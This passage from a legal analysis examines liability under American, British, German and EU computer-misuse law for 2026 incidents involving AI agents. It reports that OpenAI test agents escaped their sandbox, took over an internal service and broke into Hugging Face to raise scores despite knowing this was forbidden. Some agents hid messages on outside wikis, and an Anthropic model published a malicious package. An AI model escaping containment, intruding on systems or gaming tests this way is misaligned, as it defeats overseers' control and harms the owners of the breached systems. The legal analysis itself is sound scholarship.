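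Perplexity replied that its computers never entered Amazon's. It argued that the user's browser did, and that any intention to enter a protected page belonged to the user, who had asked for the purchase. Sriram and Nair (2025) reported that Perplexity said outside court that credentials stayed on the user's machine and that customers were entitled to choose their own assistants. Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

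The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, though it thought the question was close. It treated the case as a question of authorisation and held that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order against Perplexity on the day it was due to start, so it never took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

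At the hearing in June, the appeal judges were visibly unsure which comparison to use. Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Under that comparison, Perplexity would probably have lost, as Power Ventures did.

The court rejected it on 4 August. It found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, and held that the user, not Perplexity, was using the Assistant to get in. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

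The court had two further reasons for siding against Amazon. First, courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers. Second, the court thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury, and one that users would blame on the Assistant they had chosen.

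The claim under California law failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the statute also covers someone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's servers supplied the instructions for each step. The court accepted that the state law defines access more broadly but still identified the user as the person responsible.

The court resolved the case on the question of "access", so it never decided whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished it because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in from there looks much more like Power than like Comet. The outcome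 thus depends heavily on how the agent is engineered, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting alongside McCarthy, warns that a provider that does too much for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who accesses the site.

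Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. At that point no court had finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. The August ruling assessed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, so new evidence about how the Assistant works could still change the result.

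Amazon has started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers who used Muse on Amazon's site saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can use a password without seeing it.

### Who accesses the computer when a test goes wrong?

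The Perplexity ruling protects OpenAI and Anthropic less than it might seem to, because their agents were not acting for a customer. If an agent is only a tool, its most obvious user is the company that started it. Cooley notes that a court could also find that the company itself accessed the site if the agent were more autonomous or the company had more control over it.

OpenAI would have a weak argument if it pointed out that much of the attack on Hugging Face came from an application on Modal, the cloud computing company, and not directly from OpenAI's own servers. The shopper willingly let Perplexity use her computer, whereas the agents had taken over the Modal customer's application without permission. In Anthropic's incidents, a court could attribute the access to Anthropic, which supplied the model, or to the contractor Irregular, which supplied the test environment with the open connection.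 The American cases do not settle how a court would choose between them.

### British and European rules

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and lacks the consent of someone who has that right. A person can commit the offence without getting past a barrier or gaining access.

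The words "of that kind" matter because permission to view some accounts does not extend to similar ones, as the House of Lords held in a case that reached it in 1999. An American Express employee had been assigned certain customer accounts, but she also opened others and passed the details to accomplices who forged cards. Her login worked on all of the accounts. After *Van Buren*, an American court might well ask whether the system allowed her to open the others. British law is therefore stricter on an AI agent whose credentials give it more access than its instructions allow.

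The route of the traffic should also matter less in Britain. The Act covers causing *any* computer to perform a function in order to reach data on another, and Perplexity's servers perform functions when they direct the Assistant. The case would therefore probably not fail just because the last connection ran from the shopper's laptop, but a British court would still have to decide whether Amazon had withheld consent and whether Perplexity knew it.

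Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems sets the European Union's minimum standard. Member states must punish intentional access "without right", meaning access that neither the owner nor national law permits, where the offender commits it "by infringing a security measure". They may exempt minor cases. The directive's access offence therefore does not cover systems without protection, although a member state may adopt a stricter law. The separate offences of damaging data or seriously disrupting a system do not require the offender to infringe a security measure.

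German law keeps the security requirement. Section 202a of the Criminal Code, which largely predates the directive, punishes anyone who, without authority, overcomes security to gain access to data that are not intended for them and are specially secured against unauthorised access. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Section 303a separately forbids unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data, even if the data were not secured.

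### Do robots.txt and terms of service count as a refusal?

Owners of publicly accessible websites often publish limits on access. For example, Amazon changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to ask bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to keep out, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

American courts give requests to keep out little force under the CFAA when a page is public. A letter to hiQ did not make LinkedIn's public profiles off limits, so a general line in robots.txt is unlikely to do so. In a copyright case that the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. But the issue is not settled nationally, because another appeals court, the First Circuit, suggested in 2003 that an explicit statement on a public website could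 withdraw authorisation, and a footnote in *Van Buren* leaves room for that view.

When a computer system requires a login, a written refusal sent directly to a company can matter a great deal, and it carries more weight than general terms of service. Power Ventures lost after it was sent such a letter and blocked by technical means, and the court said that a breach of the terms alone would not have been enough. The Perplexity ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through terms of service, which suggests that breaking those terms would lead to a contract claim rather than a hacking charge.

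The directive's preamble similarly states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. In Britain, a notice may have more effect. An owner who writes "no automated access" has arguably not consented to it, and the notice helps to show that the visitor knew the access was unauthorised. If only an AI agent read the notice, it is harder to say who had that knowledge.

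Goldman finds neither extreme attractive. If every notice had the force of law, people would have to study each site's terms before visiting it. Yet Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

### Four situations

The table applies these rules to four things that agents did in 2026 or could easily do, on the assumption that someone had whatever intent or knowledge the offence requires.

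| Situation | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a password found online | Clearly unauthorised | Clearly unauthorised | Unlawful, on recent case law |
| Using a page that asks for no login | Probably lawful in the Ninth Circuit; unsettled elsewhere | Disputed: depends on the owner's consent | No access offence, because there is no security to overcome |
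| Editing a wiki open to all | Probably lawful; disputed once the owner has shut the visitor out | Probably lawful at first; disputed for mass or unwanted edits | No access offence; altering other people's text may be an offence |
| Publishing harmful code from a new account | Publishing it is mainly a breach of terms; taking data from machines that run it is very probably unlawful | Same, and supplying the code can be a separate offence | Altering data is unlawful; the access offence depends on the victim's security |

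The found password is the clearest of the four cases. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm used a current employee's password after the firm had cancelled their own access. The Ninth Circuit held that they had no authorisation, even though the colleague had lent the password willingly. Someone who finds a password has an even weaker claim to authorisation.

German courts have rejected a defence similar to the argument that a password exposed to the public no longer secures anything. A programmer had found a database password in plain text inside a program made by the software company Modern Solution, and used it to look at the database. A court in Jülich convicted him in 2024, and the regional court in Aachen upheld the conviction later that year.

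These rules cover the agents that entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials and the Anthropic models that guessed weak passwords. The use of exposed keys for the FBI's public crime statistics is less clear, since a court could treat such a key as a way to count visitors rather than to restrict access. That argument would not help an agent that used someone else's key to take private records.

Countries disagree most about pages that require no login. Such a page may be a news article that its owner wants people to read, or an internal page that somebody forgot to protect. *hiQ* clearly covers the article. The forgotten page is harder because its owner never chose to publish it, although a strict reading of the gates test would treat both pages the same way. American courts came close to deciding whether opening such a page is lawful in the case of Andrew Auernheimer, who was convicted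 after he and a colleague collected the email addresses of more than 100,000 iPad owners from unprotected AT&T web addresses. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not rule on whether the access was lawful.

In a comparable case in 2005, a British magistrates' court convicted the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert under section 1 after he altered a charity website's address to request directories above the public page. He said he was checking whether the site was a fraud. A magistrates' decision does not bind other courts, but this one shows that the absence of a login is not a complete defence in Britain. In Germany, the same request would probably fall outside section 202a if the directories were unprotected.

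An agent that edits an open wiki normally has the owner's permission, and OpenAI's read-only limit on the DSEwiki agents does not remove that permission. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, explain that older wikis accept edits through non-standard commands, which let agents write without the usual editing tools. They say the conduct fell short of hacking and was closer to spam. That seems right for the first edits, since the agents used an unusual method to make edits that the wiki let everyone make.

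The legal position became less certain once a moderator began deleting the pages. Deleting a page rejects its contents but does not necessarily ban its author, and nobody had sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter like Facebook's. If the wiki's operator had blocked the agents' IP addresses and the agents had returned from new ones, the operator could have cited *Power Ventures*. OpenAI could have cited *hiQ* and argued that a site open to everyone requires no authorisation to access.

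The operator has a better argument under British law. In a 2006 case about a teenager who had sent around five million emails to his former employer, the High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, the operator of a wiki that invites edits about programming may not have consented to thousands of messages about cheating on tests. The analogy is imperfect, because the agents wanted a place to talk and there is no sign that they meant to disrupt the wiki. The same reasoning may apply to the flood of requests for Vanderbilt University's news page, though that conduct fits offences of impairing a computer better than offences of access.

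Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI using a type of account that the registry offers to everyone. Opening the account and uploading the package probably broke PyPI's rules but probably did not violate the CFAA, unless a court accepts the publishers' argument in the Amazon case that access gained under a false identity is unauthorised.

The case that access was unlawful is stronger for the 15 systems that ran the package. Anthropic might argue that these systems installed the code themselves, just as Amazon's customers ran Comet themselves. But Comet's users knew what the Assistant was for, whereas nobody who installs a software package agrees to hand over credentials. Even the security company whose scanner runs suspicious packages on purpose had agreed only to examine them. When Mythos 5 used the scanner's credentials to go further into the company's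 systems, this was the same as logging in with a stranger's password.

The CFAA also forbids knowingly transmitting code to cause damage intentionally, and prosecutors need not prove access. It is arguable whether copying a credential counts as damage, since the statute deals with harm to data and systems. In a 2015 case about malware hidden in downloads, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside a conviction under section 202a because the trial court had not established what protection the victims' computers had. German prosecutors can fall back on section 303a if the code changed data on the machine.

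### Which country's law applies?

More than one country's law often applies to the same act. Since 2001 the CFAA has expressly covered computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. The British Act applies if the person responsible was in the United Kingdom, or if the computer holding the data was there. It also covers British nationals abroad if their act is an offence in the country where they did it. The directive requires each member state to claim jurisdiction over offenders acting on its territory and over attacks on systems there, wherever the offender is.

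Whether access is unlawful can depend on where the server is. Suppose a Californian company runs an agent that opens an unprotected internal page belonging to a firm in Manchester. If the page is on a server in Manchester, British law applies, and access without the firm's consent may be enough for an offence. If the firm rents its server in Frankfurt, British law may not apply, because neither the data nor the person responsible is in the United Kingdom. German law then applies, but there was no security to overcome. American law could apply in either case, though *hiQ* might protect the company.

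A company that rents out the machine, as Microsoft did in the DSEwiki case, is an unlikely defendant because it does not choose which websites a customer's program visits.

The wiki episode involved several countries. OpenAI is in California, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki and five other affected wikis, lives in Austria. Satter and Seetharaman also report traces of agents on the personal sites of two Polish technology workers and on a link-shortening service run by the University of Toronto. An Austrian, Polish or Canadian prosecutor could claim jurisdiction if the servers were in that country, but would still need an offence to charge, and accessing an open wiki is rarely an offence.

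Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models entered have much stronger cases, because all three legal systems forbid breaking into a locked computer. No general rule decides which country prosecutes first. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, to which the United States, Britain and Germany all belong, countries with competing claims should consult one another where appropriate. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which is easy to show when the access relied on a stolen password but difficult when the page was unlocked.

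A case may also depend on the victim coming forward. German prosecutors normally act under section 202a only if the victim files a complaint, unless they see a special public interest. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic looked for it. Leitner declined to tell Reuters whether he had contacted the authorities, and said OpenAI had not been in touch.

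## Can a company be guilty of an intrusion that nobody in it intended?

A company can commit an offence under the CFAA, because the Act counts corporations as persons. But most of the relevant offences require intentional access to a computer, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted agents to enter other people's systems. On the known facts, either company looks unlikely to be convicted, although the warnings OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack weaken its position.

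### The state of mind each offence requires

An offence's mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind it requires. Four CFAA offences could apply to the incidents of 2026. The statute treats the access and the damage separately.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Usual maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Unauthorised access that obtains information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 if done for commercial gain, to further another crime or tort, or for information worth over $5,000 |
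| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intentional access, recklessness about the damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intentional access, no mental element for the damage | 1 year |

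The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers. A company cannot go to prison, so it would pay a fine. Prosecutors could also charge individual employees.

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Reading or copying a private file does not obviously impair it, so (a)(2) fits the Anthropic incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's live database. The Hugging Face attack could also involve damage, because agents altered a private code repository and ran their own code on 41 production machines. If running that code impaired the machines' integrity, the attack passes the threshold of ten computers.

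The defendant's beliefs about permission matter too. Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that most unauthorised-access statutes require the defendant to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack authorisation. This helps Anthropic, because its staff wanted Claude to break only into simulated computers that they were entitled to attack.

A claim under (a)(5)(A) can survive when a claim of unauthorised access fails, because (a)(5)(A) does not require access. Seyfarth's *As Cars Become Computers On Wheels* (2021) discusses litigation over device performance in which a claim about a software update survived this way. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would count as a transmission. But prosecutors would have to show that someone at Anthropic knowingly caused the transmission and intended it to do damage, which makes this the hardest of the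 four offences to prove.

### Intended entry and unintended damage

In two earlier cases, *Morris* and *Bowen*, courts held people responsible for computer damage they did not want. Cohen and colleagues rely on both to argue that the CFAA could apply to AI developers.

Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across American networks in 1988, did not intend to crash any computers. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to expose weak security. His program checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if the computer reported one. Morris feared that administrators would set their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had the program copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the program would check, and computers filled up with copies and crashed. Each affected site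 spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it.

Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended this harm. The court disagreed because the word "intentionally" in the statute then in force applied only to the access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Cohen and colleagues point out that Morris's program caused damage without further direction from him, which is a fair parallel with AI agents. Morris did not choose the individual computers his program entered, so a developer cannot escape liability merely because no employee picked the target.

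The parallel fails because Morris intended to intrude. He designed his program to get into computers where he had no account and gave it a way of guessing passwords. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its agents no direct internet access and told them to use only the flaw in the test program. *Morris* therefore supports convicting a person for unwanted damage after a deliberate intrusion, but it doesn't help show that OpenAI intended to intrude.

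The opinion also quotes a 1986 Senate report that helps the developers. Congress changed the mental element in (a)(2) that year from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude what the report called "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Access from a test environment that someone accidentally left connected to the internet, as in the Anthropic and Meta cases, comes close to what the senators had in mind.

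*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) sets a lower standard for intent. A car owner claimed that an update sent by satellite radio had made his Porsche's communications unit restart constantly, draining the battery. Porsche argued that he had not alleged that Porsche, rather than the radio company, meant to send anything. Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021) reports that a federal court in Georgia let the CFAA claim proceed, holding that the access need only "not be a careless or inadvertent mistake". It was enough for the owner to allege that Porsche had sent the update or facilitated sending it.

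A prosecutor could say that a developer facilitates an intrusion by giving an agent hacking tools and a route to the internet. But the Porsche ruling decided only whether the car's owner had alleged enough for the case to continue. Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely at all, and Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement. The owner also alleged that the transmission to his car was deliberate and part of a promotional campaign, whereas nobody has suggested that OpenAI planned to send anything to Hugging Face.

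### Is it reckless to switch off the safeguards?

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it ran a highly capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the internet. A prosecutor could call this reckless, which in American criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

The argument covers only half of the offence. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, jurors must first find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Recklessness concerns only the damage that follows. Switching off the safeguards is like leaving a gate open for a dangerous dog. The dog's owner may be reckless about what it does next door, but she has not intentionally entered her neighbour's house.

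Prosecutors could try to argue that a company intended an intrusion because it knew the risk. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a rule of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. If a developer knew that its agents were practically certain to break into outside systems and ran the test anyway, a court might well find the access intentional. Disabling filters doesn't by itself show that the developer knew this, because testers routinely disable them and Anthropic found intrusions in very few of its test runs.

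Even as evidence about damage, disabled filters say little unless the company also had reason to distrust the barrier around the test.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they rely on and who approved it, since a company can use a written risk analysis to defend against a charge of recklessness. But prosecutors can use it too. If a memo identifies a serious danger and the company then runs a test without anyone acting on the memo, that would be good evidence that the company consciously disregarded the danger.

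Victims who sue under the CFAA face the same problem, because they must show that the defendant violated it. They also cannot use the Act to sue over negligent software design, so a victim who can prove only that OpenAI built a poor sandbox would have to rely on other law.

### How a company acquires intent

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts attribute its employees' acts and states of mind to it. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad, whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. In general, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. It can be liable even if it forbade the conduct. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with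 a boycott, against company policy and his manager's instructions.

Courts can also attribute knowledge to a company. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, the First Circuit allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew, even if no single employee knew everything. Other courts have been reluctant to find intent by combining employees' knowledge.

If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to raise a model's test score, OpenAI could well be guilty of that crime, even if it had instructed the engineer to leave outside systems alone. The agents did much the same thing, for the same reason and also against instructions, but an AI agent is not an employee. A legal agent has to consent to act for someone else, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and it is doubtful that software can consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*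 (2025) concludes that AI agents are "fundamentally software", and recommends using agency law as a guide to the harms that developers should prevent, without applying it directly.

A court could instead treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity. *Machines Without Principals* describes this view of machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, though it predicts that fully autonomous machines will need different treatment. If an agent is a tool, its acts may count as the developer's acts, but it has no intent that a court could attribute to the developer. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. That sentence would be damning if an engineer had written it, but if the agent is a tool, prosecutors would still need to show that a person intended the access.

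A company might also be guilty through wilful blindness. The law can treat a person who strongly suspects a fact, and deliberately avoids confirming it, as knowing it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites two relevant cases, *Viacom v. YouTube* and *Tiffany v. eBay*. Both concerned platforms whose users infringed copyrights or trade marks, and in both the appeals court required more than a general awareness that some users were breaking the law.

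A developer that stopped reading its agents' logs because it feared what they contained would be at risk under the doctrine of wilful blindness. OpenAI did not do that. Its monitoring produced alerts and its staff investigated them, though not very well. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, and knowing that an intrusion may happen is not the same as intending it.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

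OpenAI's technical report describes two months of warnings, all involving the internal service that supplied software packages to its agents:

- **8 May:** An agent in training, given a task that it could not complete offline, tried and failed to reach the internet through the service.
- **12–13 May:** Agents began using the service to leave notes for one another. Another agent, which had web access, used a Hugging Face credential that it found exposed online to look for a file.
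- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
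- **4–5 July:** Heavy agent activity made the service crash. Responders found that someone had administrator access and took the service offline.
- **5–6 July:** OpenAI removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to the software's maker.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day, having found another way through the service.

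Much of this chronology comes from an investigation after the attack, so it overstates what people knew at the time. OpenAI says the internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in May, but it is unclear whether anyone knew about the Hugging Face credential then. OpenAI also maintains that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

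The warnings would most help a prosecutor argue recklessness. By 5 July, OpenAI staff knew that agents in this test had taken over a system that was not part of their task, and two days later the company was testing again. The advice of 27 June looks worse for the company, because responders had identified the cause and the run continued for another week.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it repaired the flaws it had found and agents then got out through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. A company that fixes some flaws and misses another may be careless without being reckless. The system that agents took over in June also belonged to OpenAI, so that takeover was a clearer warning about OpenAI's own network than about other companies' computers. The forbidden internet access in May weakens this last point because it showed that agents could reach outside the network.

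None of the warnings shows that OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face. Jurors could perhaps combine what the team knew in May with what the on-call staff knew in June and the responders knew in July, but that would still amount only to knowledge of a risk. Proof that someone at OpenAI knew between 8 and 13 July that agents were entering outside systems, and let them continue, would be much more serious. OpenAI says it first found evidence of a connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

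That account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in calling the agents' actions "unintended". Outside investigators may be able to check it. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. California has since sued the company.

After the events of July, any other developer that runs a similar test behind a barrier it has not properly checked can hardly say that nobody foresaw the danger. Its recklessness would be easier to prove, though prosecutors would still have to show that the access was intentional.

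### The order to prosecute

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI, does not remove that requirement. Section 4 of the order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gives the same priority to wire fraud and identity fraud laws. It also covers people who use AI during an intrusion to commit another crime.

The order's wording fits a criminal who hacks with AI better than a developer whose test went wrong. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* points out that the order creates no new offences, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in saying that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

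### Judging the developer by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and propose two legal changes that would remove the need to find an actual intention. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence or civil claim requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonable care.

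They argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect human liberty. For example, a speaker who feared punishment for every honest mistake might say less. Programs have no liberty to protect, and a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Under their approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have resumed the ExploitGym runs on 7 July, and OpenAI could plausibly lose.

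This proposal suits compensation better than punishment. Ayres and Balkin develop it through defamation and copyright, where the usual penalty is money. Even if a program has no liberty at stake, an engineer facing prison does, so a court would still have reason to examine the engineer's state of mind. Applying the proposal to the CFAA would also punish careless access, which Congress deliberately excluded in 1986, so Congress would have to change the law.

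It may also be hard to say what a reasonable developer should foresee. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a foreseeability test suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. This objection is serious for a first incident but weaker for OpenAI in July, because its agents had already misused the same service.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a middle course between treating AI agents as mindless tools and making them legal persons. Courts would weigh a set of factors to decide when an AI system's conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and would then attribute that conduct to people or companies. This could supply the intent that is missing when the agent is treated as a tool. It would also mean convicting a company based on a state of mind that none of its employees had, which is a large step for a criminal court to take without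 legislation.

### Putting the duty on the AI system

O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves. An agent would become a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. In high-stakes uses, developers would be legally required to design agents that refuse to break the law. The developers would remain accountable too.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an agent is only a tool with the example of an imaginary knife. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. AI agents can already reason about rules to some extent, so on this view the law can fairly require them to comply.

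Another objection is that software has no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts infer human intentions from outward evidence, and could infer an agent's intentions from its instructions, training and written reasoning. They also suggest defining separate AI offences with no mental element, marked with an asterisk to avoid confusion. An offence of "unauthorised access*" would cover the Hugging Face attack without any inquiry into the mental state of the agent or anyone at OpenAI.

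Enforcement would be difficult. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. This matters less for the incidents of 2026, because each agent had an identifiable developer.

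Punishing the right AI agent is also difficult. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a penalty cannot deter an AI system if the penalty is imposed on a different one. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped running before anyone identified them. OpenAI shut down the research model later that month, but the shutdown affected every copy equally, whether or not it had joined the attack.

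*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents acting at great speed and scale could obey every existing law and still do damage through many small decisions, each harmless on its own. The flood of requests for Vanderbilt University's news page is a mild example.

The most damaging objection is the technical one in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which argues that research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to the law to be a design requirement because they accept that agents will not follow it by default. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that requirement would be for developers to meet, because many of the agents recognised that the intrusion was forbidden and went ahead anyway.

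## Who pays for the damage?

Victims can sue for compensation whether or not prosecutors bring charges, and some civil claims require proof only of carelessness. Civil law therefore fits the incidents of 2026 better than criminal law does. But the organisations that AI agents broke into will probably bear most of their own costs. The hacking statutes require intent or knowledge, courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and product liability generally applies only once a product reaches the market. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

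### Claims under the hacking statutes

A victim who sues under the CFAA has to prove that the defendant violated the Act, that the violation caused damage or loss, and that it had one of five consequences listed in the Act. Usually the only one that applies is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and a victim who relies on it can recover only economic damages. The others include physical injury, a threat to public safety and damage to certain government computers. The victim has two years to sue.

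Most companies will pass that threshold easily, because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost while a service is down. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit counted the hours that Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding, and Facebook eventually won about $80,000. Proving the violation is harder, because the access must have been intentional.

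California's own hacking statute, the CDAFA, is somewhat more favorable to victims. It sets no minimum loss, and a computer's owner can recover the reasonable costs of checking whether an intruder altered anything. The plaintiff must still show that the defendant "knowingly" accessed the computer, or caused someone to access it, without permission.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence, but plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including knowledge where the claim requires it. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

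The first suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on both laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This is the right allegation to make, but it will be difficult to prove because OpenAI investigated the alerts it received.

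LASST also has to show that it can bring the case. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue directly under the CDAFA, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the practice cost them money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument, letting a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy.

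LASST is asking for court orders and its legal fees, but not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, for what he called structural reasons, which he did not specify. One possible reason is commercial. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September.

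### Negligence

Negligence looks like the most natural claim for a victim with large costs. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent, but must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a kind of harm that courts compensate.

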